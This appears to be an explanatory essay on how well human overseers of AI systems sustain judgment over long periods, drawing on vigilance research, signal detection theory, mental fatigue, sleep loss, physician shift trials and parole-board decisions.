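# Does human judgment stay reliable over extremely long stretches of oversight work?

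## What would it mean for an overseer's judgment to stay reliable?

An overseer is a person or system that checks another system's actions or outputs and can approve, reject or correct them. In human oversight of AI, the overseer is a person, who may be called a reviewer, operator, auditor or safety officer. Most plans for keeping powerful AI safe include an overseer, and many require that overseer to keep judging well for a very long time. The required time ranges from a working day in some plans to centuries in a few philosophical proposals.

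According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the purpose of human oversight under the European Union's AI Act is to prevent or minimise the risks that high-risk systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other safeguards. Overseers must be able to follow the system's operation, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. *Article 14* will take effect on 2 December 2027 for one list of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another.

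Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having an overseer in place is not enough. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### Monitoring and deliberation

Oversight involves two jobs that make different mental demands. Monitoring means watching a stream of events for rare problems. Almost every minute of a lifeguard's shift is uneventful, but the lifeguard is there for the few seconds when a swimmer goes under. Deliberation means reasoning at length towards a judgment, as a juror does after a week of testimony. The juror already has the evidence and isn't waiting for something to happen.

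AI work involves both jobs. Someone is monitoring when they check an AI coding agent's proposed commands for one that would wipe a database. A committee is deliberating when it decides whether the safety evidence for a new model justifies its release. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish time-critical decisions, such as overseeing autonomous vehicles, from high-stakes deliberative ones in medicine and the courts. One organisation may need oversight at several speeds. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on the spot, while other staff review aggregate data over days or weeks for problems that no single report would reveal.

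Evidence about one job does not automatically apply to the other. The same researchers write that people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring, but this is a claim about watching. A person who has stopped noticing blips on a screen might still be able to reason soundly about a hard case.

The difference matters more as AI takes over monitoring. According to Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, and the human operators may struggle to verify the resulting system of oversight. Supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills is called scalable oversight. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judges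 their arguments instead of evaluating the underlying task directly. Another is recursive reward modelling, which uses a hierarchy of learned evaluators. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this hierarchy still ultimately depends on human judgment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. If laboratories do adopt them, people will do much less monitoring. They will still have to deliberate, though less often, and more will depend on each verdict.

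### From minutes to subjective centuries

"A long time" can mean anything from half an hour in psychology to several lifetimes in philosophy. The table lists five lengths of time, with an example of oversight work for each. The last column converts them for a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain.

| Stretch | Example of oversight work | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
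| Minutes (say 30) | One unbroken watch over a live system | 1.8 seconds |
| A shift (8 hours) | A day of approving or rejecting an agent's requests | 29 seconds |
| Months (say 6) | A posting to a small, closed oversight team | 4.4 hours |
| A career (40 years) | Judging similar cases for a working life | Just over two weeks |
| A subjective century | Deliberating about values before an irreversible choice | 36.5 days |

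Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. For people, it roughly matches calendar time. An emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. If a computer ran the emulation faster than a brain runs, the emulation would experience more time than passed on the calendar. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar day would contain 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. An overseer running at that speed would experience about 96 years during a manager's five-week holiday.

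The figure of 1,000 is a round number for illustration. Nobody has built an emulation of a person, so nobody knows how fast one would run. The arithmetic only converts durations, so it doesn't show whether the mind would judge the same way after those 96 years as it did at the start.

### Four ways for judgment to fail

A reviewer who approves or rejects an AI agent's requests to share customer data might have a momentary lapse, in which their attention wanders for a few seconds and they approve a bad request without reading it. They then read the next request properly.

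By the seventh hour the problem is more general. The reviewer reads less carefully and is less willing to make the effort. Psychologists call this mental fatigue, a state of impaired thinking and reduced willingness to exert effort after prolonged mental work. It is temporary, and a night's sleep should relieve it.

Judgment drift is a systematic change over time in the standard a judge applies to the same kind of case. For example, a reviewer two years into the job approves requests they would have refused in the first month. The reviewer is alert, a holiday doesn't restore the earlier standard, and they may well feel that the standard never changed.

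The reviewer's values may also have changed, so that they now care less about privacy and more about convenience. Their record of approvals could look exactly like that of a reviewer who has drifted. The way to tell the two apart is to show the reviewer an old refusal and ask about it. A reviewer who has merely drifted may be uncomfortable and become stricter, while one whose values have changed will say the refusal was a mistake.

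These failures need different fixes. A second reader catches many lapses, and rest relieves fatigue. Slipping old cases into the queue unannounced will expose drift. Old cases can't settle a dispute about values, because they only record what the earlier reviewer cared about.

Adding more judges is the obvious remedy for all of this, and it works well against error that is random and independent. Suppose each judge scores the riskiness of a system on a 100-point scale, with a random error whose standard deviation, σ, is 10 points. The average of n judges then has a standard error of σ/√n, which is 2 points for 25 judges and 1 point for 100. Now let every judge drift 5 points towards leniency. With b for the shared drift, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the panel becomes

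√(b² + σ²/n)

The panel's average is typically off by 5.4 points with 25 judges and by 5.0 with 10,000, because adding judges reduces random error but not the error they share. Lapses of attention mostly add random error, since two people seldom lapse at the same moment. Drift is more likely to be shared among judges who trained together and see the same cases, and fatigue can be shared too if the whole panel works the night shift.

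### Signal detection theory

An overseer who starts to miss more problems may have become less able to recognise them, or may want more evidence before speaking up. The detection rate alone is not enough to separate these explanations, but signal detection theory provides a way to do so under certain assumptions. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the theory to Gustav Fechner's 1860 proposal that a sensation is a noisy measurement, so that the same weight feels a little heavier on one lift than on the next.

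The theory works like this. Every case produces some strength of evidence in the observer's mind. Harmless cases produce less on average and real problems produce more, but both vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The observer sets a threshold and reports a problem whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two proportions then describe the performance: the hit rate H, the share of real problems that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless cases that the observer reports by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

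d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) about −1 and z(0.023) about −2. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero the observer cannot tell problems from harmless cases at all. The response criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks, and a positive value means that the observer demands more evidence before reporting anything. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

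An overseer might check 1,000 agent actions early in a shift and another 1,000 late in it, with 100 dangerous actions in each batch.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.16 | 0.023 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
| Criterion c | −½(1 − 1) = 0 | −½(0 − 2) = 1 |
| Dangerous actions caught, of 100 | 84 | 50 |
| Harmless actions stopped, of 900 | 144 | about 21 |
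| Correct decisions overall | 84% | 93% |

Detection has dropped sharply because the overseer has become less ready to call an action dangerous. The overseer can still distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones exactly as well as before. The percentage of correct decisions (bottom row) rose from 84% to 93% while the number of missed dangers rose from 16 to 50, so a manager who tracked only that percentage would see an improvement.

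In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022) had 28 students watch four rotating patterns for 30 minutes and press a key whenever one fell out of step. Hits fell from 69.2% in the first ten minutes to 59.6% in the last ten. This decline in detecting rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the criterion, c, rose from 0.96 to 1.15. Factory inspectors also often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of criterion. The cause matters in practice because remedies for a shifted criterion would fail if the problem were a loss of sensitivity.

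The formulas separate sensitivity from criterion cleanly only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and yes-or-no answers can't be used to test either assumption. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) describes a further difficulty when problems are rare. A loss of sensitivity should increase false alarms and a stricter criterion should reduce them, but if there are hardly any false alarms at the start, they can't fall much, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The students in the pupillometry experiment raised false alarms on only about 1% of occasions, and that rate did not change significantly, so the case for a pure criterion shift is weaker there than the figures for c suggest.

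Lapses also distort these estimates, because the basic model doesn't account for brief inattention. Suppose the early-shift overseer fails to notice one action in five and lets it pass. H becomes 0.67 and F becomes 0.13, and the formulas give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.35, which wrongly suggests that both sensitivity and criterion have changed. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, an online experiment with 129 people, estimated lapses separately. It found decisive evidence that lapses increased, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only slight evidence for reduced sensitivity.

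In the worked example, three overseers who err independently and decide by majority miss about 7% of dangerous actions early in the shift, while one overseer alone misses 16%. Once all three have moved to the late-shift criterion, their majority decision misses 50%, the same as a single overseer. A panel of any odd size would also miss 50%.

### The same answer and the right answer

In the narrow sense, an overseer's judgment is reliable if they give the same answer whenever they see the same case, whether or not that answer is correct. An overseer who approves every request is perfectly reliable in this sense, but useless. Wixted makes the point with a memory test that contains only faces the person has seen before. Someone who answers "yes" to all 25 scores 100%, however good or bad their memory is. Similarly, an overseer who rejects everything would score 100% on a test that contains only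 dangerous actions.

When two people judge the same case differently, at least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement alone cannot identify which. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that researchers later found this was partly because the radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a lenient threshold and re-examine the positives with a strict one.

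A changed judgment is not necessarily a worse one. If one action in ten is dangerous and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the criterion that minimises total harm is the natural logarithm of 9 (the odds against danger) divided by d′. For the overseer whose criterion moved from 0 to 1, that is about 1.1. An overseer who began the shift expecting half the actions to be dangerous, and learned from experience that few were, should have moved to roughly where this one ended up. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0 and the same movement is a serious deterioration. The hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether the change is learning or decay without knowing how common danger is and how bad each mistake is.

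Monitoring usually supplies that knowledge eventually. People find out whether the database survived or whether the patient was ill, and they can check whether the new standard predicts outcomes better than the old one did. Deliberation about an empirical question may get a similar check after a longer wait, but deliberation about what to value may never get one. Without agreement on what counts as a hit, no one can calculate a hit rate or d′. An outsider has to rely on less exact tests: whether the judge can point to an argument or experience that prompted the change, whether the judge still holds the new view after a rest, and whether a fresh colleague who hears the same argument changes their view in the same way. The judge's own confidence is weak evidence, since someone whose standards had slipped over many years would probably use the slipped standards to assess the reasons as well.

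## How quickly does attention fail during a single watch?

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed the blips that indicated a submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on the alertness of tank crews, traces research on the vigilance decrement to this problem. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and in 1948 he published the results of a laboratory task that psychologists have copied and varied ever since.

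### Mackworth's clock test

The apparatus looked like a clock with a blank white face and a single six-inch pointer. The pointer moved the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step (Shalev, 2022, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). Each participant was alone in the room and had to report every skip. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in 100 was a signal. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

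Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. People who took a break recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried to counteract the decline. One group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it rose sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals then, but the warning had no effect. Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, reports that benzedrine, an amphetamine, kept performance steady throughout the watch, while dummy tablets did nothing.

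### The size and speed of the decline

Other laboratories soon found similar curves. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three of them, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70% and ended slightly above 50%.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, performance fell only slightly, and nearly all of the drop came within about 35 minutes. Performance fell further with moving signals, which Teichner attributed to eye fatigue as well as failing attention. He harshly criticized the data because most participants had hardly practised and few experimenters had measured how well a fresh observer could see the signal. Many also reported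 one average for each 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest. No study fully met his criteria, so he relaxed them.

At least half of the eventual loss usually occurs in the first 15 minutes, and the loss comes faster in demanding tasks. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which pictures appear one after another, most for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten for 1,120. People who have to pick out the longer ones get measurably worse within three minutes. Shalev says it is an open question whether this is the same phenomenon as Mackworth's.

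The smooth curve describes groups, and individuals rarely follow it, so rotating everyone after 20 minutes will be too late for some people and needlessly early for others. Performance can also be poor without declining. In some auditory experiments that Broadbent discusses, performance did not decline during the session, but participants needed much louder sounds throughout than they would have if they had been expecting a signal.

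### Why performance declines

One theory, resource depletion, holds that judging every event takes effort, which drains a limited mental supply that is slow to refill. Performance should therefore decline faster when the watching is harder. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once in 1963, the decline began with the first signal. But Adams and colleagues, also in the 1960s, used displays with between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours. The telephone call is also hard for this theory to explain, since a message can't restore a depleted supply. One possible answer, suggested by Christie and Schrater in 2015, is that the brain holds a reserve of stored fuel, glycogen, and draws on it when the reward justifies doing so. There is not yet good evidence that glycogen plays this role.

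According to underload theories, by contrast, attention fails because the task is too dull to hold it and the mind wanders. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2000 that people reported being off-task more often as a watch went on. If idleness caused the decline, giving people more to do should help. In a 1956 version of the clock test, Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews had people press one key for each ordinary movement and another for each skip, about 3,600 presses an hour. Performance declined just as before. Pressing a key every second may be as boring as watching, so this result is stronger evidence against idleness as the cause than against boredom.

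A third possibility is falling arousal. The brain may need steady stimulation to stay alert, and a quiet room with a monotonous display doesn't provide it. Benzedrine's effect and some work on jumping spiders fit this idea. Over three periods of about four minutes, the spiders' detections fell from roughly 57% to 40%, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%. In a follow-up experiment, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline.

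One of Broadbent's own experiments is hard to explain by falling arousal. People watched twenty dials and acted whenever one showed a dangerous reading, which stayed there until they responded. They were as quick at the end as at the start, though drowsy people should have slowed down. Fraser found something similar when people looked for an oversized circle. Their performance declined when each circle was visible for one second but held steady when it was visible for more than two. Broadbent proposed that attention lapses briefly, and more often as the watch goes on. A short signal can fall entirely within a lapse, while a long one is still there when attention returns.

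The remaining theory, the opportunity-cost model, treats the decline as a change of priorities. It holds that people have as much capacity at the end of a watch as at the beginning, but they weigh the task, mostly unconsciously, against other things they could do with their minds, and gradually put less effort into it. If so, incentives and scrutiny should restore performance. After failing to find the usual decline, Fraser suspected that his presence in the room was the reason. He tested this and found that performance improved sharply when the experimenter stayed. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the competing theories, cites a 2019 experiment by Reteig and colleagues in which rewards produced only a brief improvement. If capacity had not declined, the rewards should have kept working for as long as they were offered. The theory could explain this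 result by adding that the pull of other goals keeps growing, but it would then fit almost any result.

Most reviewers now think that several of these processes operate together, in proportions that depend on the task. They may well be right, but Teichner complained in 1972 that every theory could account for the decline, which he took as a sign of how little anyone understood it. Theories that combine overload and underload suggest that a moderate workload should be best. In 2022, Luna and colleagues found a pronounced decline at low and high loads and none at moderate loads, but later studies have not always reproduced this result.

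### Weaker perception or a stricter criterion?

In 1963 two teams used signal detection theory to test whether watchers become less able to detect signals (lower sensitivity) or less willing to report them (a stricter criterion). Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity held. But Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell.

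For a while, the evidence favoured a change in criterion as the explanation. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that the criterion almost always became stricter as a watch went on. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that how quickly attention fails depends on the task. His participants listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. In one version, the sounds were bursts of noise and the signal was a tone inside a burst, so people could judge each sound on its own. In the other, every sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so people had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms both fell in every condition, as they would if people became more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other sounds,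 fell only when people had to compare tones with memory at 30 sounds a minute.

The largest pooled analysis pointed to a more widespread loss. See and colleagues (1995) gathered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. The average drop was 0.73 (the median was 0.55), but these figures look larger than they would on the ordinary effect-size scale because See and colleagues divided each drop by the error term for change over time, which is usually smaller than the spread between people.

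Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artefact. In many modern vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so a stricter criterion for reporting a signal can look like a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose, for example, that an observer's true sensitivity stays at 4 for the whole watch while the criterion moves from 1 to 1.5. The hit rate drops from 84% to 69%, and the false-alarm rate drops from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 4,300. With only 300 harmless events in each half of the watch, the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either half. The formulas don't work with a rate of zero, so researchers commonly enter half a false alarm instead. Estimated sensitivity then falls from 3.9 to 3.4, even though true sensitivity hasn't changed, and the criterion appears to move only half as far as it did.

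Thomson and colleagues tested the argument by asking people to watch for words that named four-legged creatures. One group also saw words for creatures without four legs, which are easy to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall across all the words, but when the researchers compared the targets only with the words for other creatures, sensitivity held steady and the criterion became stricter. In a large data set that Luna and colleagues published in 2021, sensitivity appeared to fall only in people whose false-alarm rates started near zero.

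Fraulini and colleagues disputed the theory and methods behind Thomson and colleagues' argument in 2017, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues overlooked large parts of the literature. The most telling counter-evidence, also among the oldest, comes from Mackworth and Taylor, who found a decline in sensitivity that a shortage of false alarms can't explain. Their participants made many false alarms in most conditions, and sensitivity fell even when the task forced them to choose between alternatives, which makes the criterion irrelevant.

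Skinner and Giesbrecht want researchers to use a version of their three-minute picture task that provokes more false alarms, so that they can measure sensitivity properly and reproduce the decline several times in a session. Jerison had already objected to this kind of remedy in the 1970s, because real watchkeepers seldom raise false alarms and a task altered to produce them might no longer be the task that needs explaining.

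On balance, the evidence for a stricter criterion is stronger than the evidence for a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity does seem to fall when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. An overseer who skims an agent's log for unusually large payments has a similar task, and displaying the normal range next to each payment might help by removing the need to remember it.

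Craig argued in 1978, from an analysis of 30 studies, that the criterion becomes stricter because people start out expecting too many signals and correct themselves as the watch goes on. Experimenters may have encouraged the mistake, since they typically gave people a short practice session with signals coming much faster than in the real test. But people who had learned the true rate should remember it, and both Bakan and Norman Mackworth found that the decline appeared again in a second test a few days later.

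### When the target is rare

People miss more signals when they expect them to be rare, even without a long watch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in 100 did. In this low-prevalence effect, people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

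Baddeley and Colquhoun found a related pattern in 1969, when they asked people to spot a slightly larger disc in a row of six. They varied how often a larger disc appeared, from 2% of rows to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common.

Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In 2013 Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added test mammograms to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers in the test images, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

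Tests of human overseers are therefore likely to overestimate how well they perform. A test in which half of the AI's actions are dangerous is quick to run and gives precise results, but it measures performance under the conditions that make detection easiest. Serious failures in deployment may be much rarer than one in 100, and the miss rate could then be higher than 30%.

Rarity also makes the problem hard to notice. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer checks 500 a day. The reviewer will encounter a dangerous action about once every 20 working days, or a dozen times a year. An organisation would need years of records to estimate that reviewer's miss rate, and it would first have to find the misses.

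### Does this happen in real jobs?

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory. He says experimenters give people a tedious task they would never choose, don't let them move around or vary the pace, and then attribute the resulting decline to a human limitation.

Some of the best field evidence, from breast cancer screening in England, shows no sign that readers detect fewer cancers as they work through a batch of mammograms. Two people read every mammogram there. In a trial covering about 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through some batches in the same order as the first and others in a different order. If readers tire during a batch, a different order should mean that the two are least alert for different women, so the pair should catch more cancers. The detection rates were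 almost the same, at 0.88% with different orders and 0.87% with the same order.

Attention certainly declines in some jobs. The research began with radar observers who were missing submarines on real patrols, before anyone had built a clock test. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also cites studies of automated driving, in which drivers get worse at detecting critical events over time even in realistic conditions, and similar findings in surveillance and military monitoring.

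Differences in how long the signal lasts and who controls the pace help reconcile these results. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides to move on. Laboratory tasks with long-lasting signals often show no decline either, and people perform better on laboratory tasks when they control the pace. A driver supervising an automated car has neither advantage, because hazards arrive without warning and soon pass. For AI oversight, the design of the job therefore probably matters more than its title. A reviewer who opens one request at a time resembles the radiologist, while someone watching a live feed of an agent's actions is closer to the radar observer. However, the clinic experiment showed that the radiologist's working conditions don't eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

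### What helps

Rest is the most dependable remedy. On Mackworth's task, a half-hour break restored performance completely, a gain of about 10% of detections. Much shorter pauses may be enough. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, detections declined much less when people stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes, which took up about a tenth of their watching time. If two overseers alternate, someone can always be watching the screen.

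Feedback reduced or eliminated the decline in Mackworth's experiments. But feedback is hard to give in real oversight, because someone has to know about a miss before they can tell the overseer. Changing the display is often easier. People detect signals better when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds, and Broadbent's results with dials suggest that a warning should stay visible until someone deals with it. Sounds also tend to hold attention better than visual signals.

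Training can help considerably with familiar signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised for several hundred trials, until they recognised the targets automatically, and their performance then stayed stable for the whole watch. People who train with frequent signals also detect more signals later, whether those are common or rare. An AI overseer can learn to recognise a command that deletes a database automatically, but this requires knowing in advance what the target looks like, so it doesn't work for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

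Inserted test signals make targets less rare. Airport screening systems project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they caught them. This also gives screeners feedback they seldom get from real threats and lets managers measure how often screeners miss the test images. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people, once targets became rare again, keep a better criterion for deciding whether one was present.

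An overseer who becomes readier to report danger will also stop more harmless actions. If test signals fully restored the late-shift criterion in the earlier worked example, the overseer would catch 34 more dangerous actions and wrongly stop about 123 more harmless ones. Tests that look different from real failures would help less, because people would learn to spot the tests.

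## Do long hours also damage careful reasoning?

Errors in deliberation are harder to detect than errors in monitoring. An experimenter who makes a clock hand skip knows whether the watcher caught it, but a parole ruling or a decision to release an AI model usually has no known correct answer to check against. Researchers have had to use substitutes, such as medical errors that a second doctor can confirm or changes in a judge's rulings over a day, and they still disagree about how much these reveal.

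### Mental fatigue in the laboratory

*Approaches to inducing mental fatigue* (Goodman, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 studies of how mental fatigue affects the body. Participants usually do a demanding task for a fixed time and, on another day, watch a video or do an easier task. In 38 of the studies, the demanding task was a version of the Stroop test, in which the word "red" might appear in blue ink and the person has to name the ink colour. The tasks lasted between 4 and 100 minutes.

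Researchers look for fatigue by asking people how tired they feel, checking for slower or less accurate responses, or taking physical measurements. In the studies that Goodman and colleagues pooled, heart rate rose slightly (by 0.23 standard deviations) and blood pressure somewhat more, but cortisol, glucose and lactate did not change detectably. Longer tasks raised heart rate no more than shorter ones did. These measurements are weak evidence about reasoning, since someone who is concentrating well may also have a faster heartbeat.

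In *A novel protocol to induce mental fatigue*, Hassan, Jones and Buckingham (2023) criticise researchers for relying on self-reports and rarely confirming that performance has fallen. Performance does seem to fall after prolonged mental work. In *Mental Fatigue Negatively Impacts Cognitive and Physical Performance Outcomes* (2025), a randomised trial with 117 people, such work impaired both cognitive and physical performance. But these tasks are short, and an overseer's day is much longer than 100 minutes.

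Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, in *A neuro-metabolic account* (2022), tested people for a little over six hours, which is closer to a working day. One group did hard memory and attention tasks and another did easy versions. Between tasks, both groups made economic choices, such as whether to take a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. Only the hard-task group shifted during the day towards rewards that came sooner or took less effort. By the end, brain scans of that group also showed more glutamate, a chemical messenger, in a region of the prefrontal cortex involved in cognitive control. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that hard thinking leaves behind potentially toxic substances, and that having to clear them makes further effort more demanding.

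In the experiment, people's willingness to wait or work for a reward changed. This doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, because these choices had no right answers. A person who takes €40 today over €50 next month may prefer it. An overseer in the same state might follow an argument well but not bother to open the appendix that contains its weak point.

### Two weeks of short nights

Lost sleep has larger and better-documented effects. In 2003 Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues published an experiment in which 48 healthy adults lived in a laboratory. Three groups spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and a fourth group went without sleep for three days. Everyone repeatedly took tests, including tests of reaction time, matching digits to symbols, and mental arithmetic.

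The four-hour and six-hour groups got worse day after day. According to the abstract, sleeping six hours or less a night produced deficits equivalent to as many as two nights without any sleep. That figure combines the two groups, though people often quote it as the result for six hours. The six-hour group ended up about as impaired as people who had missed one night (see *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*). Only the four-hour group reached the two-night level, and it did so on reaction-time lapses and digit matching but reached only the one-night level on arithmetic.

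Across all the groups, the best predictor of lapses was the total time a person had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. This implies that people need about eight hours and ten minutes of sleep a night on average. A reviewer who sleeps six hours a night would add a little over two hours of excess waking time every day, or about 30 hours over two weeks.

All three tests measure alertness and speed, so they are closer to monitoring than to deliberation. In 2010, Lim and Dinges pooled 70 articles on short-term sleep deprivation and found that the effect depended heavily on the kind of task. Lapses in simple attention increased by about 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by about 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

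This is the best evidence that careful reasoning holds up better than watching does, but reasoning tests are usually short and put everything the person needs on one page. Someone judging the safety evidence for a new AI model has to read hundreds of pages and remember what they read days earlier. If their attention lapses while they are reading, their reasoning may be sound but based on incomplete facts.

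### Hospital shifts

Doctors in training used to routinely work shifts of 24 hours or more, which let researchers study real decisions by very tired people. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned interns in one hospital's intensive care units to one of two schedules. On the traditional schedule, every other shift lasted at least 24 hours. The new schedule had no such shifts and fewer hours each week. The table shows the interns' serious errors, meaning those that harmed a patient or easily could have.

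| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 99.7 | 82.5 | 1.2 |
| Procedural | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Diagnostic | 18.6 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Other | 9.3 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| All | 136.0 | 100.1 | 1.4 |

Diagnosis, the part of the job most like deliberation, suffered by far the most. There were few diagnostic errors overall, so the ratio of 5.6 is less certain than it looks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that exhaustion doesn't affect reasoning. A companion study, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004), found that interns on the new schedule slept almost six hours more each week and had less than half as many attentional failures when they worked at night.

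Later, larger trials found that patients did no worse when trainees could work longer shifts. In 2016 Bilimoria and colleagues reported on 117 American surgical training programmes, some of which were allowed to ignore the limits on shift length. About 9% of patients died or had serious complications in both groups. In 2019 Silber and colleagues compared 63 internal medicine programmes and also found that patients were no more likely to die in programmes with flexible shift lengths. Both groups in these trials still had to keep to an average of 80 hours a week, so the difference in fatigue was probably smaller than in the 2004 trial.

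Landrigan then led a trial, published in 2020, that again eliminated 24-hour shifts, in six paediatric intensive care units. This time the doctors on shorter shifts made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. Each doctor also looked after more patients, because the hospitals hadn't hired enough people to cover the shorter shifts. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter shifts no longer appeared harmful.

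A doctor's workload can affect their decisions at any point in a shift. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) used two years of records from a San Francisco emergency department, where patients arrived and were assigned to doctors more or less at random. They estimated each doctor's load from the complexity of the other patients the doctor had treated in the previous 90 minutes. Under the heaviest loads, doctors ordered 19% more of the common tests than under the lightest, but 16% fewer of the rare tests that target a specific diagnosis. They were also 28% more likely to admit similar patients to hospital. The extra patients they admitted were healthier than usual, which suggests that busy doctors were being more cautious. Orders for medication, which need less thought, did not change.

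An AI company that cuts its reviewers' shifts from ten hours to six could easily repeat the hospitals' mistake. If the number of requests stays the same and the company doesn't hire more reviewers, each reviewer will be fresher but have less time for each request.

### The parole judges

Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions pushes people towards easier ones. The most famous evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average. They heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch.

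Judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of each of the day's three sessions, but nearly none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges chose the easiest decision, which was to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for refusals, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

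The argument depends on whether the order of the cases was effectively random. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was, because a prisoner's place in the queue depended on when their lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't see the proceedings. The judge decided when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The gravity of the crime, the time served and the prisoner's record showed no pattern across the session that could explain the decline.

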